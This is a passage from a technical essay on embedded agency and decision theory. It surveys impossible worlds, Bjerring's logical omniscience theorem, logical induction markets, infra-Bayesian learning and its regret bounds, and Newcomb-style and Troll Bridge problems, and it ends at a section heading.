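An embedded agent doesn't need to settle what the English word "would" means. But if Williamson is right that counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are all true, the agent can't use them to rank its options and needs another way of asking "what if". His account of the rule of thumb describes one, in which people accept whichever conclusion they reach first when a supposition leads to both C and not-C, and then stop looking. However, an agent that reasons this way resembles the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which acts on the first proof it finds, even if that proof is spurious.

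### Adding impossible worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of an impossible world, including a way things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail. A world can meet one definition without meeting another. Popieluch quotes Graham Priest's comparison with physics, in which a world's laws might permit things to go faster than light even though everything there moves slowly. Similarly, a world might have different logical laws without anything logically impossible happening in it.

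Nolan's extension of the closest-worlds theory keeps its basic form. Let the selection function choose from impossible worlds as well as possible ones, so that

A > C is true when C is true in all the closest A-worlds, possible or impossible.

There is now an impossible world where Hobbes squares the circle and the sick children don't care. If this world is closer to the actual world than every world where he squares the circle and they do care, the two sentences get the truth values they seem to have. Nolan also proposed that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. Impossible worlds then don't affect counterfactuals whose antecedents are possible, so the theory agrees with Lewis on those.

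Substitution fails here too, because "91 is prime" and "this program returns 10" are true in the same possible worlds, namely none, but in different impossible worlds. It fails even if every world settles every question.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem could now consider the closest world where its program, with its text unchanged, returns 10. If the payout rule is also unchanged there, the agent gets $10. The old difficulty returns if the agent has a twin. Both copies of the program return 10 in one impossible world, while only the agent's copy does in another, and adding impossible worlds doesn't determine which is closer. The ordering must also place the trivial world, in which every sentence is true, far from the actual world, since otherwise every option could again lead to every outcome.

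One could add fewer worlds. Ferreira (2018), in *The Problem of Counterpossibles*, considers a moderate non-vacuism that uses only worlds that obey logic, though other necessary truths may fail in them. 91 could be prime in such a world, because logic alone doesn't rule this out if the axioms of arithmetic can change. But the world would have to break some axiom or change what "times" means, and a defender of the theory would have to say which.

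These worlds, as described so far, can be total. A total world settles every question, so one where 91 is prime must settle how many rows of thirteen 91 coins would make. If the answer is seven, 91 is divisible by 13 and so isn't prime. If it is any other number, the multiplication table is wrong. A partial state can make "91 is prime" true without settling anything about coins or multiplication.

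### Bjerring's result

How much this difference matters depends on what the agent can notice. A competent reasoner with limited time should rule out "it is raining and it is not raining" at once, but may miss an error in a long calculation. David Lewis wrote to Graham Priest that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but did not understand what separated them from blatantly impossible ones.

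Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, makes the distinction precise for propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if a reasoner can derive a contradiction from it with at most one application of a basic rule of inference. Other inconsistent sets are subtly inconsistent. Bjerring then proves that no collection of worlds satisfies all three of these conditions:

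- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- All of them are total.
- None of them is blatantly impossible.

To see why, suppose a program takes 1,000 steps to return 5. Let S0 correctly describe its starting state, S1 its state after one step, and so on, up to S1000, which is "the program returns 5". The computer's rules give us "if S0 then S1", "if S1 then S2" and the rest. Take a world that contains S0, all 1,000 conditionals and the negation of S1000. If the world is total, then for each intermediate description it also contains either that description or its negation. One of the descriptions must be the first whose negation is in the world, say S617. The world then contains S616, "if S616 then S617" and "not S617", so one application of modus ponens produces a contradiction.

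The general proof works the same way. It concerns total worlds that never contain both a sentence and its negation. Suppose such a world also gets every conditional right, meaning that it contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. If we count each of the simplest sentences as true exactly when the world contains it, the usual truth tables make every sentence in the world true, so the world is logically possible. An impossible world of this kind must therefore get some conditional wrong. Either it contains A, "if A then B" and "not B", or it contains the negation of "if A then B" together with "not A" or B. Since that negation amounts to "A and not B", a reasoner can expose either mistake in one step.

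This is a problem for the usual model of knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every world it hasn't ruled out. If the agent rules out all blatantly impossible worlds, only possible ones remain, and it knows every logical truth. If it leaves some blatantly impossible worlds in, it may fail to notice that A contradicts not-A. The model can't represent an agent between these extremes, as any real agent is. The exact result depends on which inferences count as a single step, but Bjerring notes that in most standard systems a few steps would still expose every impossible world. He expects similar results for stronger logics.

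The theorem doesn't apply to partial states, because it assumes that worlds are total. A partial state can contain S0, the 1,000 rules and "not S1000" while leaving out the 999 descriptions in between. No single step then exposes the contradiction, and finding it would require roughly the whole calculation. This is the clearest advantage of incompleteness so far, since total worlds can't have it however we rank them.

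But a state can't leave out just anything. Bjerring gives the example of a partial world where only "A and B" is true, and A and B themselves are both open. A competent reasoner who accepts "A and B" also accepts A, so this world does not represent a real possibility for that reasoner. Suppose we therefore require every state to contain whatever follows in one step from what it already contains. The state with the 1,000 rules must then contain S1, then S2, and eventually S1000 as well as its negation. Applying this requirement repeatedly brings back the full calculation. To avoid this, some states have to leave out consequences that any competent reasoner would draw.

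Bjerring left open whether a theory of partial worlds could strike the right balance, but later argued in *Problems in Epistemic Space* that "the prospects look dim" for a space of worlds that models ordinary reasoners. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper ask what a reasoner can come to believe after a given amount of reasoning, rather than what it already believes. This suits an agent with a deadline. If it has time for 200 steps, it can start from the state with the 1,000 rules, draw the easy consequences, and act before it reaches the contradiction. With time for 1,000 steps, it would need to remove a premise first.

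Besides leaving gaps in a state, one can omit the intermediate steps by shrinking the language, as Bjerring points out. If the language has sentences for the program's starting state and its output but none for the states in between, a world can be total for that language and still combine the right start with the wrong output. Both methods help because they omit the calculation, and both require someone to decide which calculation to omit.

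### Prices for unsettled sentences

For claims that nobody has settled, an agent needs probabilities as well as a list of alternatives. It could spread them over impossible worlds, but Elliott (2019) notes in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that most of the propositions in such a model are not expressed by any sentence. If a language has three sentences, and every combination of them counts as a world, there are 8 worlds and 2^8 = 256 propositions, each a set of worlds. Only three of these sets consist of exactly the worlds where a particular sentence is true. The model can also assign probabilities to the other 253, but it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe any of them.

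Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities directly to sentences. It works like a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, an algorithm sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is a strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of days.

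To value a trader's shares on a given day, we consider every assignment of truth values that obeys propositional logic and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the most it might have gained grows without limit, while the most it might have lost never exceeds some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run one. Their algorithm considers more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing.

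Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of pi is 7" at 15 cents, for one distant digit after another. If the digits behave as if random, about one in ten is a 7. A trader that sells a share each time gains about 5 cents per share on average, and its profits grow without limit. So the price must approach 10 cents, unless some trader can quickly find a pattern in the digits. In the same way, sentences that follow a recognizable pattern of theorems come to have high prices, often long before the prover reaches them.

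Each truth assignment used to value the shares makes every sentence either true or false. Until the prover works out the digit, some assignments make it 7 and others make it 3, although only one value is mathematically possible. These assignments are consistent with Bjerring's theorem because they break no rule of propositional logic. The list of theorems proved so far is incomplete, and each new theorem removes some of the assignments.

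The guarantee is about the long run, and it doesn't specify how many days the market needs to correct a particular mistake. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. An embedded agent would need an approximation, which might not have the same guarantee.

### A bet on a digit

Suppose an agent with good prices of this kind has one minute to decide whether to buy a $1 ticket that pays $12 if the ten-billionth digit of pi is 7. Calculating the digit would take it an hour. Its probability for 7 is 10%, so the ticket is worth

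0.1 × $12 − $1 = $0.20

on average, and the agent should buy it. Suppose the agent could instead rent a faster computer and learn the digit in time. It would then buy the ticket only if the digit was 7, which is worth 0.1 × $11 = $1.10 before the rent. So renting the computer is better as long as it costs less than 90 cents. An agent that gave every mathematical truth a probability of 1 would never pay anything to do a calculation.

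An hour later, the agent calculates that the digit is 3. It can still work out what it would have won if the digit had been 7, by going back to its prices from before the calculation. At those prices, the digit had a 10% chance of being 7, and the ticket was certain to pay $12 if it was. Saving an earlier state of information lets the agent suppose something it has since disproved.

This works because the digit has no effect on the agent's reasoning, and the agent's choice has no effect on the digit. Neither is true when the agent reasons about its own action.

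### Mistakes that nobody profits from correcting

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and values each bill by conditioning a logical inductor on taking that bill. The market prices "the agent takes the $10" at 0.1 cents and "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" at 0.09 cents. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent therefore has a 0.09/0.1 = 90% chance of getting nothing. This gives taking the $10 an expected value of $1, so the agent takes the $5.

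A trader that knows the true payoff can sell one share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" for 0.09 cents and spend the money on nine-tenths of a share in "the agent takes the $10". If the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, the trader gains 90 cents. But if the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false, so neither share pays and the trader gains nothing. Since the wrong price leads the agent to take the $5, the price can stay wrong.

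The guarantee therefore gives little protection when an act's probability falls toward zero too quickly. If the agent takes the $10 on day n with probability 1/n², the expected number of times it ever does so is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64. This limits the trader's expected profit and the pressure on the price. If the probability is 1/n instead, the sum grows without limit, and the profit can too. Forcing the agent to explore often enough keeps mistakes costly, but the agent then learns only what happens when it explores.

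### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which knowing more about mathematics makes an agent poorer. The agent faces Newcomb's two boxes, but the predictor has much less time to compute than the agent does. The predictor briefly examines the agent's program and puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box. The agent has the predictor's program and enough time to run it, so it can work out what is in the opaque box before choosing.

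Once the agent knows this, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty. If the agent always reasons this way, even a predictor with little time to compute can foresee it, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to run the predictor's program might take one box and get $1 million. Causal decision theorists would still advise the faster agent to take both, since the contents of the opaque box are already fixed by then.

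Random exploration doesn't help if the predictor can't tell when it will happen. Suppose the agent usually takes both boxes, but takes only the opaque box in a random 1% of rounds. The predictor expects it to take both every time, so the opaque box is always empty. The agent learns that taking one box earns nothing and taking both earns $1,000.

The agent could instead make its exploration easy enough for the predictor to foresee, and choose using its market's early prices, from before those prices reflected whether this was an exploratory round. At that stage, taking one box still has a non-negligible probability. The predictor fills the opaque box when it foresees that the agent will explore by taking one box, so the early prices value taking one box at about $1 million, and the agent does so. But later prices reflect both that this is not an exploratory round and what the agent will do,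 so conditioning on the other act is unreliable again. The agent therefore has to keep using the early prices, which can be badly out of date. If it treated the bet on pi in the same way, it would buy the ticket even after learning that the digit was 3.

It is better to use the early prices to choose a policy: buy the ticket only if the digit turns out to be 7, and take one box whatever the simulation shows. The agent can then use later information where it helps, but it still has to choose how early to commit. If it commits too early, the prices may not yet reflect the fact that the predictor studies the agent's program, and if it commits too late, they may already reflect the prediction.

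Asymptotic decision theory, designed for agents that use logical inductors, is meant to avoid conditioning on acts the agent doesn't take. The agent considers candidate functions that take a strategy as input and return a payoff. It puts its own strategy into each function and keeps those whose results its logical inductor can't distinguish, in the long run, from the payoffs it actually gets. It then uses these functions to compare other strategies. The functions must also be continuous, so that a slight change in a strategy's probabilities can't cause a large jump in its payoff. Otherwise, a function could return the correct payoff for the agent's exact strategy and absurd payoffs for every other one.

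Agent Simulates Predictor shows how much the list of candidate functions matters. One function runs the predictor on whatever strategy it receives. Another always uses the predictor's prediction about the real agent. If the agent takes both boxes, both functions correctly return $1,000 for that strategy. For taking one box, however, the first returns $1 million and the second returns nothing. If the agent instead took one box and found $1 million in it, both functions would return $1 million for that strategy. They would still disagree about taking both boxes, for which the first would return $1,000 and the second $1,001,000. The agent's records of its own payoffs therefore fit both functions equally well, however long it keeps them.

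## Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

Asymptotic decision theory starts from a list of candidate functions, and its advice depends on that list. An agent much smaller than its environment has a worse problem, because every complete description it can store may be false. One response, which underlies the size test, is to let the agent learn true claims about part of its environment and leave the rest open.

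### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a weight and raises the weights of those that predict well. A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the learner is guaranteed to assign any sequence of observations at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. The learner can't keep predicting worse than the true hypothesis forever, because each worse prediction shrinks that fraction, which can't fall below 1/1,000.

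This guarantee doesn't hold if the truth isn't on the list. In an example from *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, the world consists of two bits, and the agent has considered every combination except (1, 1). When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0, even if the second is actually 1.

More data can also make a learner more confident in a mistake. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a long sequence is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent, in which nine out of every ten are 1. The agent has two hypotheses, which start with equal weights:

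- Even bits are always 0, and odd bits are tosses of a fair coin.
- Each even bit has a 20% chance of being 1, and each odd bit has a 90% chance of being 1.

The second hypothesis predicts the even bits less well, but it gains more on the odd bits than it loses on the even ones. Every 20 bits shift the odds in its favor by a factor of about 4.3, so after 200 bits the odds are about two million to one. The agent is then almost certain that each even bit has a 20% chance of being 1, even though every even bit is 0.

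The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argues in an interview with Filan (2021) that an embedded agent's hypotheses can never describe its whole environment. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself, but the environment contains the agent. Kosoy says Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objects that an agent's being smaller than the world doesn't prove it can't model the whole world. Some programs print their own source code, and an agent might similarly store a compressed description of a world that includes itself. The world would have to be regular enough to compress, and the agent would need time to work out what the description implies. An agent that has to act by a deadline may not have that time.

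### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions over complete sequences of observations. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For a single coin toss, the set could contain every distribution in which the chance of heads is between 30% and 45%.

The claim "every even bit is 0" becomes the set of all distributions that assign it probability 1. In one member, the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin. In another they are all 1, and in others they follow patterns that no computer could produce. The agent doesn't have to list them, because the short description determines the set.

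A Bayesian can't imitate the set by averaging its members, because the average is a single distribution. It gives definite probabilities to the odd bits and loses weight when those probabilities fit the bits poorly, which is how the fair-coin hypothesis lost to its rival. The set places no constraint on the odd bits, so no pattern in them counts against it.

Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of these incomplete hypotheses, some forecasting method can learn from them. If the true distribution belongs to one of the sets, the method's forecasts almost surely converge to that set. In Kosoy's example, each odd bit repeats the even bit before it. The forecaster may never learn to predict the even bits, but the probability it assigns to the next pair matching approaches 1.

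The proof adapts the market from logical induction. Each hypothesis comes with gamblers who bet against any forecast outside its set. No gambler can win without limit, so the forecasts must move toward the set.

An incomplete hypothesis can also constrain probabilities without fixing them. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30% of the time it reports one of them at random. Each reading then has at least a 10% chance, whatever the sensor is measuring. The agent can learn this without a theory of what the sensor measures. But Kosoy's theorem doesn't account for computing time, so it doesn't show that a small agent could do the forecasting.

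### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses incomplete hypotheses to choose actions. Let H(π) be the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis H allows if the agent follows policy π. The value of the policy is

V(π) = the smallest expected reward that any distribution in H(π) gives.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest value. If it has several hypotheses with prior weights, it takes the weighted average of their worst cases. It therefore uses probabilities to compare hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, call the imagined adversary who picks the worst case Murphy. (Diffractor is Appel's forum name.)

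Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In one test, it chose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm paid 1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities every round. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would do the same, but one with a different prior might not.

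The agent can also use this way of valuing policies to evaluate counterfactuals. To work out what would happen if it took the $10, the agent puts a policy of taking the $10 into H and looks at the resulting set. It never conditions on its own act, so being certain that it will take the $5 doesn't produce 0/0. If H includes the rule that each bill pays its face value, the policies of taking the $10 and taking the $5 are valued at $10 and $5, and the agent passes the own-action test.

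But H gets this result by taking the policy as an input, as Alexei's video game takes button presses. H already separates the agent's policy from everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the difficulty. An ordinary complete hypothesis that takes a policy as input would give the same two values.

### Updating without forgetting

An agent that plans for the worst case can't update by simply conditioning every distribution in its set. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them:

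- In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 for naming the other.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent should say "tails" when the coin shows tails. Its expected reward before the toss then depends on what it plans to say when the coin shows heads.

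| Plan for heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". Suppose the coin shows heads and the agent conditions each environment on that result. Either answer then gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

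The solution is to attach two numbers to each distribution: a scale λ, and an offset b that records the value of branches that didn't happen. The distribution then values a policy at

λ × (expected reward from here on) + b.

When the coin shows heads, λ becomes 1/2 in both environments, because heads had a probability of 1/2. The offset is the amount the tails branch contributed, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first environment and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in the second. These are the figures in the table, so the agent still prefers "tails". A final step rescales the values without changing their order. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes's rule.

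The agent must therefore track what it would have earned in situations it now knows didn't arise. Aryal and colleagues keep this manageable by storing only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new corners. Their agent handles small problems with finitely many outcomes.

### What the regret bounds promise

Regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing the truth in advance. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent with the best guarantee that a true hypothesis offers. Over T rounds, the regret is

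T × (the best worst-case reward per round) − (the agent's expected total reward),

in whichever environment consistent with the hypothesis makes this largest. With the two arms, the best guarantee is 0.4 per round, so an agent that earns 400 in 1,000 rounds has no regret, even if the first arm would have paid 700. Appel and Kosoy chose this modest standard because the usual one, the best act in hindsight, can be out of reach. In some problems with several steps per episode, regret against that standard must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

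Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. If the agent's regret is low for all of its hypotheses, its average reward will at least come close to the best guarantee that any true one offers. Suppose one hypothesis allows the $10 bill to be worth anything from $0 to $10. An agent with only this hypothesis would take the $5 forever and never learn what the $10 bill is worth. If it also has the true hypothesis that the bill is worth $10, it would have $5 of regret per round from taking the $5 forever, so it has to try the $10 bill to keep its regret low.

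The 2025 paper proves faster learning than earlier work. For a problem with S states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each, regret grows at most as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound was H² times the cube root of SAT². Cutting the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth now takes about 100 times as many episodes, instead of 1,000 times as many. In robust linear bandits, a simpler kind of repeated choice, the regret bound also grows with √T. It is proportional to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, while the bound in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) was proportional to the square of that number.

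These bounds count rounds of experience, not computing time, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for the first problem is not efficient. A small agent may therefore be able to hold an incomplete hypothesis but unable to run the algorithm that learns it. The setting also assumes that the same acts are available under the same constraints in every round, so it excludes agents that can shut themselves off by experimenting.

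Aryal and colleagues tested the benefits and drawbacks of pessimism. In their experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that they are in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one. The table shows the results for agents that always took the action that looked best.

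| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution made its median regret about 100 times the Bayesian's. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing from an agent's hypotheses, because the Bayesian agents gave risky worlds some probability from the start. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't yet achieve the rates that Appel and Kosoy proved possible.

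### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Worst-case planning by itself gives a poor result in Newcomb's problem. If the agent assumes nothing about the prediction, the worst case for taking only the opaque box is $0, because the box may be empty. The worst case for taking both is the $1,000 in the other box, so the agent takes both.

Kosoy and Appel change this by adding a rule to the hypothesis: if the agent's act ever contradicts the prediction, the agent goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. If the predictor is never wrong, the agent will never see a contradiction, so no observation can refute this rule. The payoffs are now as follows:

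| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an infinite reward, so only the accurate predictions affect the values. One-boxing scores 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Kosoy later found a more natural version of the infinite reward, which looks like a trick. In this version, a contradicted prediction is impossible, so the hypothesis assigns it an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the table is the same. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a version that uses losses instead of rewards. A branch in which the act contradicts the prediction loses its probability, so it adds nothing to the expected loss.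 An adversary who wants the loss to be high therefore avoids that branch.

If the agent plays repeatedly and this hypothesis is on its list, it can keep its regret low only by learning to take one box. It can learn this without reading the predictor's program or proving anything about it. The result doesn't depend on the hypothesis being incomplete, though. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* points out that the hypothesis is equivalent here to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one.

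Aryal and colleagues ran a smaller version in which the predictor could be wrong, the clear box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α dollars on average, and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent changed its choice at that value. The researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't need to learn anything.

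The same approach works for a twin with identical code. If the hypothesis treats it as impossible for the two agents to choose differently, taking the $10 is worth $10 and taking the $5 is worth $5. Learning may also be easier than with random exploration, because two deterministic agents that have seen the same things will try the $10 in the same round and both receive $10.

For the copies test, the agent must also refuse the researcher who knows about the scandal. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* works through the same case with termites in place of the scandal. There is a 1% chance that the house has termites, which would do $1 million of damage, and the demand is for $1,000. A policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The agent refuses because its policy affects the prediction but not whether there are termites.

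A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asks whether this is just conditioning on the act while giving wrong predictions a probability of zero. The author agrees that the two match in Newcomb's problem but says they differ in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

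Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates by conditioning would keep the $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its offset still includes the $5,000 from the tails branch. Someone who shares Schwarz's view of blackmail would call this a mistake, since the agent already knows it won't get the $10,000.

### Decisions the method gets wrong

Nirvana doesn't work with policies that randomize. If an agent tosses a coin to choose its boxes, any definite prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong, so even the worst case has infinite expected reward. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore consider only deterministic policies and treat any randomizing device as part of the environment. This treatment suits an embedded agent because its random number generator might be faulty or visible to others.

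A more serious failure occurs in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the million. A policy must now specify what the agent does both when the larger box is empty and when it is full.

| If empty | If full | Payoff with an accurate prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take one | Take both | $0 | $0 |
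| Take both | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the first policy, Murphy can suppose that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million. The larger box is then empty, and the agent takes it and gets nothing. The prediction was wrong, but the agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does contradicts the prediction. Murphy can therefore choose this case without sending the agent to Nirvana. The third and fourth policies tie for the best worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn $1 million.

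The method needs a condition called pseudocausality. The condition fails if a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. When it holds, a theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian problems* shows that policies optimal for the infra-Bayesian model are also optimal for the real problem, in the limit of a very patient agent. Kosoy tells Filan that the condition can be seen as a standard of fairness, since any decision theory fails in some problem designed to punish it. But the transparent-box problem doesn't single out infra-Bayesian agents, because anyone who would leave the $1,000 gets $1 million, whatever their reasons.

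A little noise helps if it makes the predictor fill the box by mistake with some probability ε. An agent that would take one box then has some chance of seeing the million and contradicting the false prediction. With infinite rewards, any such chance is enough to deter Murphy. In the version with lost probability, a single round removes only a fraction ε of the probability, so the agent needs many rounds. If ε is 1%, the chance of getting through 500 rounds without a contradiction is about 0.7%.

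### Only the most useful partial model

Abram Demski describes another limit of infra-Bayesian learning in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He calls it "a one-winner type system", in which the agent learns only the most useful of the partial models that apply, whereas logical induction learns all of them.

Suppose an agent earns $1 for each bit it guesses correctly and has two hypotheses, both true. One says that even-numbered bits are 0, and the other says that odd-numbered bits are 1. Each guarantees $1 for every two bits, because Murphy can make the agent wrong about the bits that the hypothesis leaves open. Together they would guarantee $2. But the regret bound compares the agent only with the best single hypothesis, so an agent that earns $1 for every two bits satisfies it.

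We could add the combined hypothesis to the list. Kosoy notes that a distribution satisfies two incomplete hypotheses when it is in both sets, so combining them is mathematically simple. But 20 partial hypotheses have more than a million possible combinations, and a small agent can't try them all. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster doesn't have this problem, since its forecasts converge to every true hypothesis on the list. The weakness arises when the agent goes from forecasting to acting, and Demski leaves open how far the stronger guarantee of logical induction carries over to decisions.

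### Sets of distributions and situations

An incomplete hypothesis leaves questions open, as a situation does, but it is a set of distributions over complete sequences, and each sequence specifies every bit. It is therefore closer to one of Savage's small worlds than to a situation, because a small world is a large collection of total worlds with a short description. Unlike a small world, an incomplete hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and can leave probabilities unspecified.

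The difference affects which claims a hypothesis settles. If a hypothesis leaves the third bit open, every distribution in the set still gives "the third bit is 0 or 1" a probability of 1. The hypothesis therefore settles that claim without settling which value the bit has. Humberstone's possibilities can do the same, but Fine's states can't. Logically equivalent descriptions pick out the same set, so Substitution holds, unlike in Fine's theory.

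Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment can't represent a false mathematical claim. No probability distribution gives "91 is prime" a positive probability, so the set of distributions that satisfy the claim is empty. An agent that plans for the worst case then assigns every policy infinite value, much as the closest-worlds theory makes every counterfactual about 91 being prime true. This is useful in Newcomb's problem, because it lets the agent ignore the impossible branches. But it doesn't help the agent work out what it should do if 91 were prime, because all of its policies have the same value.

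An agent can still leave a mathematical fact open by treating it as a future observation and leaving out the calculation that determines it. This resembles Bjerring's suggestion of a smaller language. Suppose the agent treats the ten-billionth digit of pi this way and can buy the $1 ticket that pays $12 if the digit is 7. In the worst case it loses the dollar, so it refuses a bet worth 20 cents on average. To accept, it needs a hypothesis that gives 7 a probability above 1/12. The prices of a logical inductor could supply that probability.

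## The Troll Bridge problem

An agent that can reason about its own program needs protection against spurious proofs. The chicken rule provides some by making the agent immediately take any act it can prove it won't take. Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent with this protection makes a different mistake. Sam Eisenstat found the underlying result, and Abram Demski presents it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. But if it crosses while the logic it reasons with is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

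The logic is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent could simply cross and collect 10. A simplified version looks like this:

```
U():
    if A() = stay: return 0
    if PA is inconsistent: return -10
    otherwise: return 10

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10": return cross
    otherwise: return stay
```

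The agent looks for a proof of the highest payoff first, which is enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent doesn't cross, and PA proves that if it crosses, the bridge blows up.

### The proof

Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves S and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". So PA proves this too.
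3. The agent can't get both 10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent does cross.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, because it uses only the text of the two programs.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

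If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing brings 10, so the agent stays. Demski's original proof applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a reader pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The version above avoids the problem by making that assumption part of S.

Staying off the bridge is not a mistake in itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski's objection is that the agent is certain crossing would end in disaster when it should be unsure, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

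Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, challenged Scott Garrabrant's idea that if "A implies C" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not C", then perhaps C would happen if A were true. Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of up to length n. The length of the proof that the risky act fails then grows only logarithmically with n. Any proof that the act succeeds must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take the act. Garrabrant's idea therefore implies that the act would fail.

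### Why the prior makes no difference

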